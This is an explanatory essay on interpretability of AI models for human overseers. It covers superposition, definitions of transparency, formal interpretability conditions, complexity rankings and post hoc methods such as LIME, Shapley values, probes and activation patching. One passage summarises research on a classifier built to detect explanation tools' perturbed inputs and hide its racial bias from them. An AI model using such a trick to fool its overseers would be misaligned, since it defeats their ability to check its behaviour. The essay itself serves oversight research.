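# Interpretability as a property of AI systems: what would make a hierarchical or structured model transparent to human overseers

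## Why can people not simply read an AI model, and what does it mean for one to be hierarchical?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how an AI model produces its outputs, well enough for some stated purpose such as predicting the model's behaviour or correcting a fault in it. Researchers define the word in several competing ways, but they all start from the difficulty that a training procedure produces a modern AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good, without developers writing the rules by which the model answers a question. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

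That is awkward for overseers, the people or teams responsible for approving, monitoring, correcting or stopping an AI system. One proposal is to build the model as a hierarchy, so that they can follow a few steps at the top and look further down only when something seems wrong. Whether this helps depends on what the levels contain, which is hard to judge without knowing what a model consists of.

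### A network small enough to read

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplication and addition. Take a made-up spam filter with two inputs: the number of links in a message, and a 1 if the sender is in the user's address book (0 if not). A message with three links arrives from a known sender, so the input is (3, 1). The network first computes two intermediate numbers, A and B, replacing any negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU):

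- A = max(0, 1×3 − 2×1) = 1
- B = max(0, −1×3 + 2×1) = 0

From these it computes a score for each possible answer:

- spam = 2×A − 1×B = 2
- not spam = −1×A + 3×B = −1

The eight multipliers (1, −2, −1, 2, 2, −1, −1, 3) are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every message. A and B are activations, numbers that exist only while the network processes this message. Each step that turns one list of numbers into the next is a layer, and the list in the middle, (1, 0), is a hidden state. The final scores, 2 and −1, are logits. The University of Washington's *Neural Networks* lecture slides point out that logits can be negative, so dividing each by their total would not give sensible probabilities. The usual remedy is to raise the constant e to the power of each logit and divide each result by the total of the results, which here gives a 95% probability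 of spam.

A person can read this network because they only need to understand A and B. A rises with the number of links and falls if the sender is known. B is above zero only for a known sender who includes fewer than two links.

Language models use the same ingredients in a design called the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a hidden state. In each layer, attention blocks bring in information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, a small network rather like the spam filter, works on each position alone. Both add their results to the token's hidden state. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes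 it as the only channel through which the parts of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into one logit for each token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities and samples the next token (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

### Why having every parameter is not enough

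In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the parameters of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with enough storage can inspect them all. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one parameter per second, a person would need about 89,000 years to look at them all, and about 3,300 years to look at the ones in use at any one time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The design has its own variants of attention and the residual stream, but its ingredients are the ones described above. The Kimi K3 model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168. That comes to roughly 670,000 hidden-state numbers for a single token, and they are different for the next one.

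Size alone might not make a network unreadable. Engineers maintain programs with millions of lines, partly because other engineers named the functions and variables. A network's parts have no names, and it isn't even clear what the parts are. The obvious candidates are the neurons (which produce activations such as A and B), attention heads, and layers shown in the architecture diagram. Sharkey and colleagues review attempts to use each of these and find that none divides a network cleanly. Neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, and some representations seem to spread over many layers.

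There is also a mathematical reason not to expect each number in a transformer's hidden states to have its own meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. If we scramble the embeddings with a reversible linear transformation and build the reverse transformation into the weights that come next, the model behaves identically, even though the numbers in the embeddings are different. So there is no reason why the 4,012th number in a hidden state should mean anything in particular. Inside a layer, applying an operation like ReLU to each number separately makes training more likely to line up meanings with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

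A network may also have learned things a person would not think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues describe an image model that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. They also describe a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), which had learned a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect.

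The last obstacle is superposition, which is when a layer of a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of the word without firmly committing to any, but they generally treat a feature as a direction among the activations, meaning a fixed mixture of them. Because there are more features than dimensions, these directions overlap.

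*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits three features into two activations. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two. French is (1, 0), dog is (−0.5, 0.87) and, say, "the text is a question" is (−0.5, −0.87). The hidden state is the sum of the arrows for the features present. To read a feature back, we multiply the hidden state by that feature's arrow, number by number, add the products and replace a negative total with zero.

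| Features present | Hidden state | French, dog and question as read back |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly. Two that appear together are each recovered at half strength, and all three cancel, leaving the same hidden state as a text with none of them. Someone who watched only the first activation would see it rise for French and fall for both dogs and questions, and would have trouble naming it.

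Training can produce arrangements like this. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing an extra feature helps whenever that feature is present, and the overlap does harm mainly when features are present together, so the rarer the features are, the smaller the harm is relative to the benefit. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many overlapping features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

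These were toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. They did report that neurons in large language models rarely correspond to clean features, which superposition would produce. But this can also happen without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, every neuron responds to both, and undoing the rotation fully recovers the features.

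Superposition also makes it risky to conclude that a feature is absent. Suppose a single activation equals one feature's value minus another's, and each feature is present 1% of the time, independently. By the formulas in Shi and colleagues' survey, a readout that uses ReLU accounts for about 99% of the variation in each feature, while the best purely linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are. An overseer who ran only the linear test could conclude that the model barely represents a feature that the ReLU readout recovers almost completely. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features drawn from a much longer list, are one attempt to separate such overlapping features.

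### What overseers have to decide

Overseers include the committee at an AI company that approves a release, a doctor looking at a model's reading of a scan, and the engineer called when something breaks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act describes part of the job for systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as consolidated in July 2026, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. Knowing when to halt it takes insight into the model, unless the trouble is already visible from outside.

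Article 14 is about systems in use, but overseers also have work to do before release and after a failure. Across these stages they face four decisions, each requiring different knowledge. To decide whether to release a model, they need to know how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. To decide whether to trust an output, they have to judge a single case, often with little time. To find what caused a failure, they have to trace a bad output back to some part of the model or its training. To judge whether a repair worked, they need to know whether the change removed the cause and what else it altered.

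The spam filter shows how a readable model helps with the last two. Suppose users complain that it blocks newsletters from people they know, such as the three-link message above. An engineer traces the numbers back and finds that B was zero because a weight of 2 on "known sender" could not outweigh three links. The engineer raises that weight to 4, so B becomes 1, the logits become 1 and 2, and the probability of spam falls from 95% to 27%. The weight multiplies an input that is 0 for strangers, so no stranger's message gets a new score. For known senders, B is still zero when a message has four or more links, so those scores don't change either. The engineer has now checked the side effects for every possible message without running the filter on any of them.

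Nobody can do this with a model that has 2.8 trillion parameters. The developer retrains the model, tests it on the cases that failed and a sample of others, and finds that it now gets them right. This is useful evidence that the fault is gone, but the fault may still affect cases the developer didn't test.

### Four structures that people call hierarchical

A hierarchy is attractive because it might give a large model something like the short, nameable steps of the small one. But people use the word for at least four different arrangements, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

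One kind of hierarchy consists of levels of concepts, from broad to narrow. For example, a photo app labels a picture "animal", then "dog", then "beagle". This hierarchy is in the meanings of the labels and need not match the order in which the network works them out. The network may well settle on "beagle" directly, and the app then looks up the two broader labels in a table.

A model can be hierarchical in the sense that it makes a decision in stages. For example, a hospital system might first decide whether a scan shows anything abnormal and, only if it does, decide which disease is present. An overseer can then ask which stage a mistake came from. How useful the answer is depends on what passes between the stages. If the second stage also receives the whole scan, it can name a disease without using the first stage's finding, and without the overseer noticing.

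In some hierarchical systems, modules run at different speeds or levels of abstraction. In a delivery robot, one module picks the next street every minute or so and another adjusts the wheels a hundred times a second. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle-solving network from 2025, also has a slow module and a fast one. The robot's slow module might pass on a street name, which anyone can check, but a neural network's slow module usually passes on a hidden state, which has all the difficulties described above.

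One kind of hierarchical system delegates subtasks to other models. For example, a coding assistant might assign one model to write tests and another to fix the bug, then assemble the results. The instructions are usually in ordinary language, so an overseer can read which model assigned each task and which received it. Each model doing the work is still as hard to read as it would be on its own.

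A model can be structured and still be hard to read, as Kimi K3 shows. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, in this case 16 out of 896. This looks a lot like a decision in stages, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) credits explicit routing with giving a clear and traceable path through the model. A log can record which experts ran, but there are more than 10^33 ways to choose 16 experts at nearly every layer, and the experts are numbered rather than labelled by function. An overseer can learn little from the route until somebody works out what each expert does.

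Gao and colleagues survey what they call intrinsic interpretability, which developers build into a model's architecture and training. The alternative is post hoc explanation, in which researchers use a separate method to explain a finished model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues count a model as intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. They still include designs that let some information bypass those parts, though such designs lose some fidelity. In the photo app, one could test this by changing "dog" to "cat" inside the model and seeing whether it still answers "beagle".

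## What does it mean to call a model interpretable or transparent?

Interpretability depends on whether a model's labels affect its answers, whether those labels are accurate, and whether the model is small enough to follow. People who use the word often have only one of these in mind. Changing a model's "dog" label to "cat" could change its answer even if the model is far too big to follow or the "dog" label really responds to grass. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and argued that the word covers several distinct ideas.

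He also argued that, although accuracy is much easier to measure, people ask for interpretability when the training score leaves out something they care about. One of his examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the records, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have treated them less aggressively.

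### Three senses of transparency

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of how a model works, and he distinguishes three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the learning procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

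Three example models show how these differ. Two are decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which every path ends in an answer, or leaf. One tree has 7 leaves and the other has 10,000. The third is a linear model that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results.

The small tree has six questions, so a person can learn all of it. The large one has 9,999, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but if it is balanced, any single prediction needs at most 14 of them. For this reason, Lipton suggests that simulatability has two subtypes, one based on model size and one based on the work needed for a prediction. The linear model does badly on both. At five seconds per multiplication, one prediction takes about 14 hours.

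Decomposability has little to do with size. The question "Is diastolic blood pressure over 150?" is equally clear in a small tree and a large one. If the inputs are anonymous ("Is measurement 12 above 0.4?"), even a small tree isn't decomposable, although a person can still simulate it perfectly.

Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model, though they look easy to explain, can change with the choice of inputs. He mentions the association between vaccination and flu, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated, and 1% of them catch flu, against 2% of the unvaccinated. Among 1,000 old people, 900 are vaccinated, and 8% of them catch flu, against 16% of the unvaccinated. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups. But most vaccinated people are old, so overall 7.3% of the vaccinated catch flu and only 3.4% of the unvaccinated. A linear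 model with vaccination as its only input gives it a weight of +3.9 percentage points. Adding age as a second input changes that weight to −4.5. In the model with 10,000 inputs, every weight depends in this way on the other 9,999 inputs.

Linear models are more algorithmically transparent than decision trees. Given enough data and no redundant inputs, training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution. The usual methods for growing a decision tree choose one question at a time and don't guarantee the best tree, whatever its size.

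| | Tree, 7 leaves | Tree, 10,000 leaves | Linear model, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person learn the whole model? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a person work through one prediction? | Yes | Yes, if balanced | Not in a reasonable time |
| Does each part have an intuitive explanation? | If the inputs do | If the inputs do | Weights can mislead |
| Does training reach a provably unique solution? | Not usually | Not usually | Yes, under mild conditions |

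Whether a decision tree is interpretable depends on the tree and on the sense of "interpretable". Lipton concludes that decision trees, linear models and rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree. The spam filter with eight weights is an example of such a network.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Lipton contrasts transparency with post hoc explanation, which includes written justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, and lists of similar cases. Post hoc explanations have the advantage that people can use them on an opaque model without reducing its performance. Lipton thinks humans are interpretable only in this sense, since we may decide by one process and explain our decisions by another.

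An explanation can mislead if it is plausible but not faithful. It is plausible if it sounds right to people, and faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and researchers trained a second to explain them by imitating what human players had said. The training didn't reward the second model for giving the first one's actual reasons. He compares this with university admissions, where "leadership" and "originality" have sometimes been used to disguise racial or gender discrimination.

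Asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation given is that her income is too low. Most people would find that convincing. To test whether the explanation is faithful, the bank has to raise the income in the application and see whether the model still rejects her.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

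Lipton treats models as mathematical objects, but overseers deal with programs that run on computers. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency, none of which guarantees the others: functional transparency (knowing the algorithm), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries it out) and run transparency (knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used).

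An engineer who knows all eight weights of the spam filter has functional transparency. The engineer could not tell from the weights that the code counts every image in a message as a link, which is a structural matter. If the address book failed to load one morning, so that every sender counted as a stranger, the engineer would have to look at that morning's run to find out. Research on interpreting neural networks is mostly about functional transparency, and it would miss both faults.

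Creel's terms overlap confusingly with Lipton's. His algorithmic transparency covers only the learning procedure, while her functional transparency covers both that procedure and what the model has learned. She also restricts her analysis to skilled and knowledgeable people, so a system could count as transparent by her definition even if most of the people it affects can't understand it.

### Measuring interpretability with and without people

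Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort ways of evaluating interpretability by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. In an example from *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), doctors make diagnoses with a system's help, and researchers compare their performance with a reasonable baseline. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. This helps because the target users are often hard to recruit, as *Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes. In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a formal property, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, without involving people.

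Counting leaves is easy, but by that measure the 7-leaf tree would score best even though its inputs are anonymous. In a passage quoted in *Explanation from Specification* (2020), Doshi-Velez and Kim say this approach is most appropriate for kinds of model that researchers have already validated, and that the challenge is to decide which properties to measure. They also proposed a large table recording how well each method does on each real task. They hypothesized that a few underlying factors, such as the user's expertise and whether the question concerns one case or the whole model, might explain the results.

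### Five conditions for a designer

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, August 2026) defines a model as inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. This is more exact than "each part has an intuitive explanation," which is too vague to build to. The explanations in this definition are attributions, which give each token or concept a number for its contribution to a logit. The definition is relative to a type of attribution, a set of interventions (changes to the input or to the model's internal variables), a list of human descriptions for those variables, a tolerance ξ, and a coverage threshold ζ.

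Nativeness means that the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output, much as Gao and colleagues require. A photo app fails this test if it only looks up "dog" after producing its output. A probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a finished model's hidden states, has a similar weakness, because it can detect the concept perfectly even if the model never uses that concept.

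Agreement means that the explanation predicts what an intervention will do:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the change in the logit after the intervention, and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution implied beforehand. The spam filter shows how an explanation can fail. A common kind of attribution uses the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes for a tiny change in an input. For the three-link message from a known sender, the spam logit is 2, and its gradient is 2 per link. The attribution correctly implies that removing one link lowers the logit by 2, but it also implies that removing all three lowers it by 6. The logit falls by only 4, because A stops at zero and B becomes positive. The gap is 2, so the explanation fails if ξ is 1. Whether a gap of 2 matters depends on the decision. With two possible answers, it can be the difference between a probability of 50% and one of 88%.

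Validity means that training has prepared the model for the interventions. Suppose researchers cover part of a scan with a black square and the model's disease score drops. If the training scans contained no black squares, the drop may be due more to the square than to what it covered. For language models, Madsen and colleagues address this by masking random tokens throughout training, so that inputs with missing tokens resemble the training data.

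Interpretation means that each variable's description is accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable described as "sports" that also carries information about gender. That description is incomplete, a fault known as leakage. Nativeness, agreement and validity can all still hold, because the attribution may correctly predict what happens when somebody changes the variable.

Coverage means that the named variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and that the explanation reports the rest. The team's design makes each logit a sum of contributions from concepts plus a residual. If a logit of 5 consists of 0.3 from concepts and 4.7 from the residual, the sum is exact, but the concepts explain only 6% of the logit, which is below any sensible ζ.

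These conditions improve on "intuitive" because a designer can trace a failure to something specific. Madsen and colleagues match each one to a change in how they train models. They also say that meeting all five does not make a whole model understandable. The concepts may come out of a large conventional network that nobody can follow, and in the team's Steerling-8B the concept module has only 4% of the parameters.

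The conditions also don't limit the number of variables. Suppose the linear model's 10,000 inputs all have clear meanings, and its training included examples with inputs missing. The inputs feed directly into the output, the weights predict the effect of any change exactly, and there is no residual. The model can then meet every condition even though calculating one prediction by hand still takes 14 hours.

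### Definitions that start from a user

Another approach defines interpretability relative to a user. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a model interpretable to a user if translating the model's output into the user's terms always gives the same answer the user would reach by reasoning from the translated input. Formally, τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x, where m is the model, h is the user's reasoning and τ is the translation.

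Interpretability comes in degrees, because the two routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. Any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation, but this is hard to check. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. If the answer depends on only ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 cases to check. Barbiero and colleagues prove that this kind of shortcut works only if the concepts keep the information relevant to the task and the translation is sound, meaning that a concept and its translation apply to the same objects.

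The basic definition seems too broad, though, because a model can meet it merely by agreeing with the person. A photo classifier that is always right about dogs satisfies it for anyone who can recognise a dog, however opaque the network is. When a classifier makes mistakes, its answers differ from the person's, so under this definition it stops being interpretable in the cases where an overseer most needs to interpret it.

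A stricter version requires the intermediate concepts to match as well. A model can fail this requirement even when all its answers are correct. In the same paper's example, a model sorts images of zeros and ones into even and odd, but its concept labelled "one" responds to zeros and its concept labelled "zero" responds to ones. If the model calls an image even whenever "one" is active, every answer is correct although both labels are backwards. To detect the error, somebody has to compare the concepts themselves with human labels.

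Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, go further by trying to derive a model's design from assumptions about its user. They imagine a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited reasoning capacity, and adopt three premises. The model and the user must agree on what each concept means. The output must depend only on those concepts. The model must combine them in a way simple enough for the user to reason about.

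Each premise becomes a symmetry, a rule about what must happen to the model when something else changes:

- Any change that makes an object bigger in the user's judgement must also raise the model's number for "size". Only the direction matters, since the units are arbitrary.
- Any change that leaves all the concepts as they were must leave the output as it was.
- The form of the last rule depends on what the user can handle. If that is straight lines, the output at a concept value c must equal the average of the outputs at c + δ and c − δ. Linear functions pass. The function c² fails, because the average is too high by δ².

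A designer can build these rules into the architecture or add training penalties that encourage the model to follow them but don't guarantee it. For the rule that the output depends only on concepts, the penalty is the share of the output's squared sensitivity that comes from anything else. For example, an apple detector might have size and roundness as its only concepts, with a score that changes by 2 per unit of size, 1 per unit of roundness and 3 per unit of background brightness. The squares are 4, 1 and 9, so the penalty is 9/14, or about 0.64, compared with 0 for a model that follows the rule perfectly.

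Existing models can fail at the stage of agreeing on meanings. In a test reported in the 2026 paper, researchers made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and asked two vision-language models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, which of two copies was redder. Swapping the images could change the answer. The researchers then ranked the images by matching Moondream2's internal representations to examples already sorted by redness, and got the order exactly right. So Moondream2 contained the information, and the fault was probably in how it turned that information into an answer.

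*The Standard Interpretable Model* also classes linear models and decision trees as failing all three symmetries by default, because they are built on the assumption that their inputs are concepts the user shares. This criticism is fair for a tree that splits on individual pixels, but it seems harsh for one that splits on blood pressure.

Unlike the Guide Labs conditions, this theory can account for the user's limits, and its example of what to exclude is a rule with a thousand conditions. But the designer has to specify those limits. If the designer specifies only that the user can handle linear functions, the model with 10,000 inputs still counts as interpretable.

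### Ranking models by how hard they are to question

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model, without considering the user. They wanted to know whether the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks has a mathematical counterpart.

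A small example makes their questions easier to follow. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings and 2 for a guarantor, subtracts 4 for a missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant with a steady job and savings, but no guarantor or missed payments, gets 8 points, so the lender approves the application.

The smallest change that would reverse the decision is losing the job, which leaves 3 points. The smallest set of facts that guarantees approval, whatever the other facts are, is the job and the clean payment record, which together ensure at least 5 points. If we know only that somebody has a job, six of the eight combinations of the other facts lead to approval.

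With four yes-or-no facts, anyone can check all the cases. Barceló and colleagues ask how the work grows with the size of the model and the number of inputs, in the worst case:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
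| Number of combinations that lead to approval | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the work grows at a manageable rate as the input gets larger. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems that keeps this growth manageable in the worst case. Complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are even harder. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if the question falls into an easier category for the first class than for the second.

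All three questions are easier to answer for trees than for neural networks. The first two are also easier for linear models than for networks. The third is equally hard for both, although an efficient method can approximate the count for linear models and probably not for networks. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. In a linear model, one can find the smallest guaranteeing set by sorting the facts by importance and taking the most important first, as in the lending example. No such ordering works for a tree, because the importance of one answer depends on the others.

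Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the idea that depth makes a network harder to interpret. If an unproved assumption of a standard kind holds and the weights have limited precision, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. Later work, such as *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), examines when a computer can efficiently explain the combined output of several models.

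The ranking roughly matches the folklore, which is reassuring, but it leaves out most of what an overseer would care about. It compares whole classes of models, so the trees with 7 and 10,000 leaves get the same rating. It describes worst cases, which may be rare in practice. A computer may quickly find a set of 4,000 facts that guarantees a decision, but no person will read them all, and the facts may be anonymous measurements. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only explanations of individual decisions, that the ranking depends on the questions they chose, and that most other definitions, unlike theirs, refer to people.

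### Interpretable to whom, and for what?

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "transparency" can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the person trying to understand it. The definitions above work best as descriptions of a relation between the system and the person.

Suppose a bank uses the linear model with 10,000 inputs to decide on loans, and three people have different questions about that same model. A rejected applicant asks for the smallest change that would have got her approved, and a computer finds it almost at once. An auditor who asks whether postcodes affect decisions can look up the weights, but he has to know what the other inputs are before he can say what those weights mean. A loan officer wants to predict the model's decisions in her head, and she can't.

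A claim that a model is interpretable should specify which question about the model is to be answered, who must be able to answer it, and how much error is acceptable. The folklore that trees and linear models are interpretable specifies none of these. Barceló and colleagues specify the question but not the audience, and they mostly require exact answers. Madsen and colleagues specify the question and the acceptable error, but their audience is a person with suitable expertise and no particular limits on time or memory. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* specifies a user and allows for degrees, but its only question is whether the user can reach the same result as the model.

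*The Standard Interpretable Model* comes closest to denying that interpretability is relative. It argues that once the premises are fixed, a model's interpretability is an objective, formal matter that researchers can settle without a user study. This is right about the mathematics, and the paper accepts that the choice of premises depends on the user. But a proof can only show that a model suits an idealised user with a given vocabulary and capacity. Researchers still need experiments on people to find out whether a particular doctor or engineer resembles that user.

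## How are models explained that were not built to be interpretable?

Developers rarely build large language models to meet Madsen and colleagues' five conditions, so an overseer who wants to know how an ordinary model works has to use post hoc explanation. The methods range from comparing inputs with outputs to going deep inside the model and replacing whole layers with parts that people can name. An overseer can answer more questions with the deeper methods, but it is harder to tell when their results are wrong.

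### Crediting the inputs

Input attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. It addresses questions like "Which facts in this application led to the rejection?"

One way to get the numbers is to fit a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the complicated model's behaviour near a single input. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

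L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, L measures how badly the simple model g matches f on the altered copies, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original input, and Ω penalises complexity in g. The simple model is usually linear, and its weights are the attribution.

But the weights depend on which copies count as similar. In the spam filter, messages from a known sender with zero, one, two, three and four links get spam logits of −2, −1, 0, 2 and 4. A straight line fitted to the messages with two to four links rises by 2 per link, but one fitted to those with zero to three links rises by only 1.3. A dishonest developer can also exploit the altered copies. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that judged real defendants' records by race but switched to an irrelevant feature when the input looked like an altered copy,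 so LIME's explanations pointed to the irrelevant feature.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to AI models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method starts from a baseline input and switches the features to their real values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. The order matters, so it averages over all possible orders. With n features, feature i gets

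φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their real values, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i.

The three-link message from a known sender has a spam logit of 2, and the baseline, a stranger's message with no links, has a logit of 0. Switching the links first raises the logit from 0 to 6, and switching the sender then lowers it to 2. Switching the sender first lowers the logit from 0 to −2, and switching the links then raises it to 2. So the links add 6 in one order and 4 in the other, averaging 5, and the sender's average is −3. With 30 features, there are over a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

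Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), also starts from a baseline x′, but it moves all the features towards their real values together, in a straight line. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance each feature moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the gradient stays at 2 per link and −4 for a known sender along the whole line, so the links get 3 × 2 = 6 and the sender gets −4. These add up to 2, as the Shapley values did, but they are different numbers. A different baseline changes both sets:

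| Contributions to the spam logit | Baseline: stranger, no links | Baseline: stranger, one link |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Links 5, sender −3 | Links 3.5, sender −3.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Links 6, sender −4 | Links 4, sender −4 |

All four attributions are correct by their own definitions, but an overseer is more likely to want to know what would happen if the same sender removed all three links. The logit would fall by 4, whereas the attributions that use a linkless baseline give 5 or 6. The Shapley value differs from 4 because it mixes the effect for a known sender (4) with the effect for a stranger (6).

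Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for reasonably rich classes of models, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model responds to changes in its input. Someone who wants to know the effect of a particular change should probably make it and run the model again.

### Reading the hidden states

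Attribution cannot tell an overseer whether a model has worked out something that never appears in the input or output, such as that a user is a child. A probe can test for this. Researchers collect hidden states from texts they have already labelled, and train a small classifier such as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into a probability. If the probe predicts the labels of new texts well, then the hidden states contain the information.

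A model may never use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Suppose we add a third activation, C, to the spam filter, set it equal to the number of images in the message, and give it outgoing weights of zero. A probe could read the number of images perfectly from C, but C would have no effect on the logits.

Trained networks can also contain information they do not need for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense never varied and so could not help. Probes could still recover the property from the models. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from a language model's hidden states and measured the effect on its predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate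 how much removing that property affected the predictions.

Probes are still useful as detectors that take little compute. An overseer who wants an alarm for harmful requests may not care whether the model uses the information the probe detects, as long as the alarm goes off at the right times. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that his team at Google DeepMind had found simple probes better than sparse autoencoders, a far more elaborate method, at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind.

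### Changing an activation

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the answer. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that get different answers, copies one or more activations from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. A common measure is the share of the difference that the copying restores:

recovery = (D_patched − D_original) / (D_source − D_original)

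Here D is a measure of the output, often the difference between two logits. For the spam filter, D can be the spam logit minus the not-spam logit. A three-link message from a known sender has A = 1, B = 0 and D = 3, so the filter blocks it. A one-link message from the same sender has A = 0, B = 1 and D = −4, so it gets through. If we copy B from the one-link run into the three-link run, D falls to −1, which recovers 4/7, or 57%, of the difference between the runs. Copying A instead recovers 43%, so B accounts for slightly more of the difference than A.

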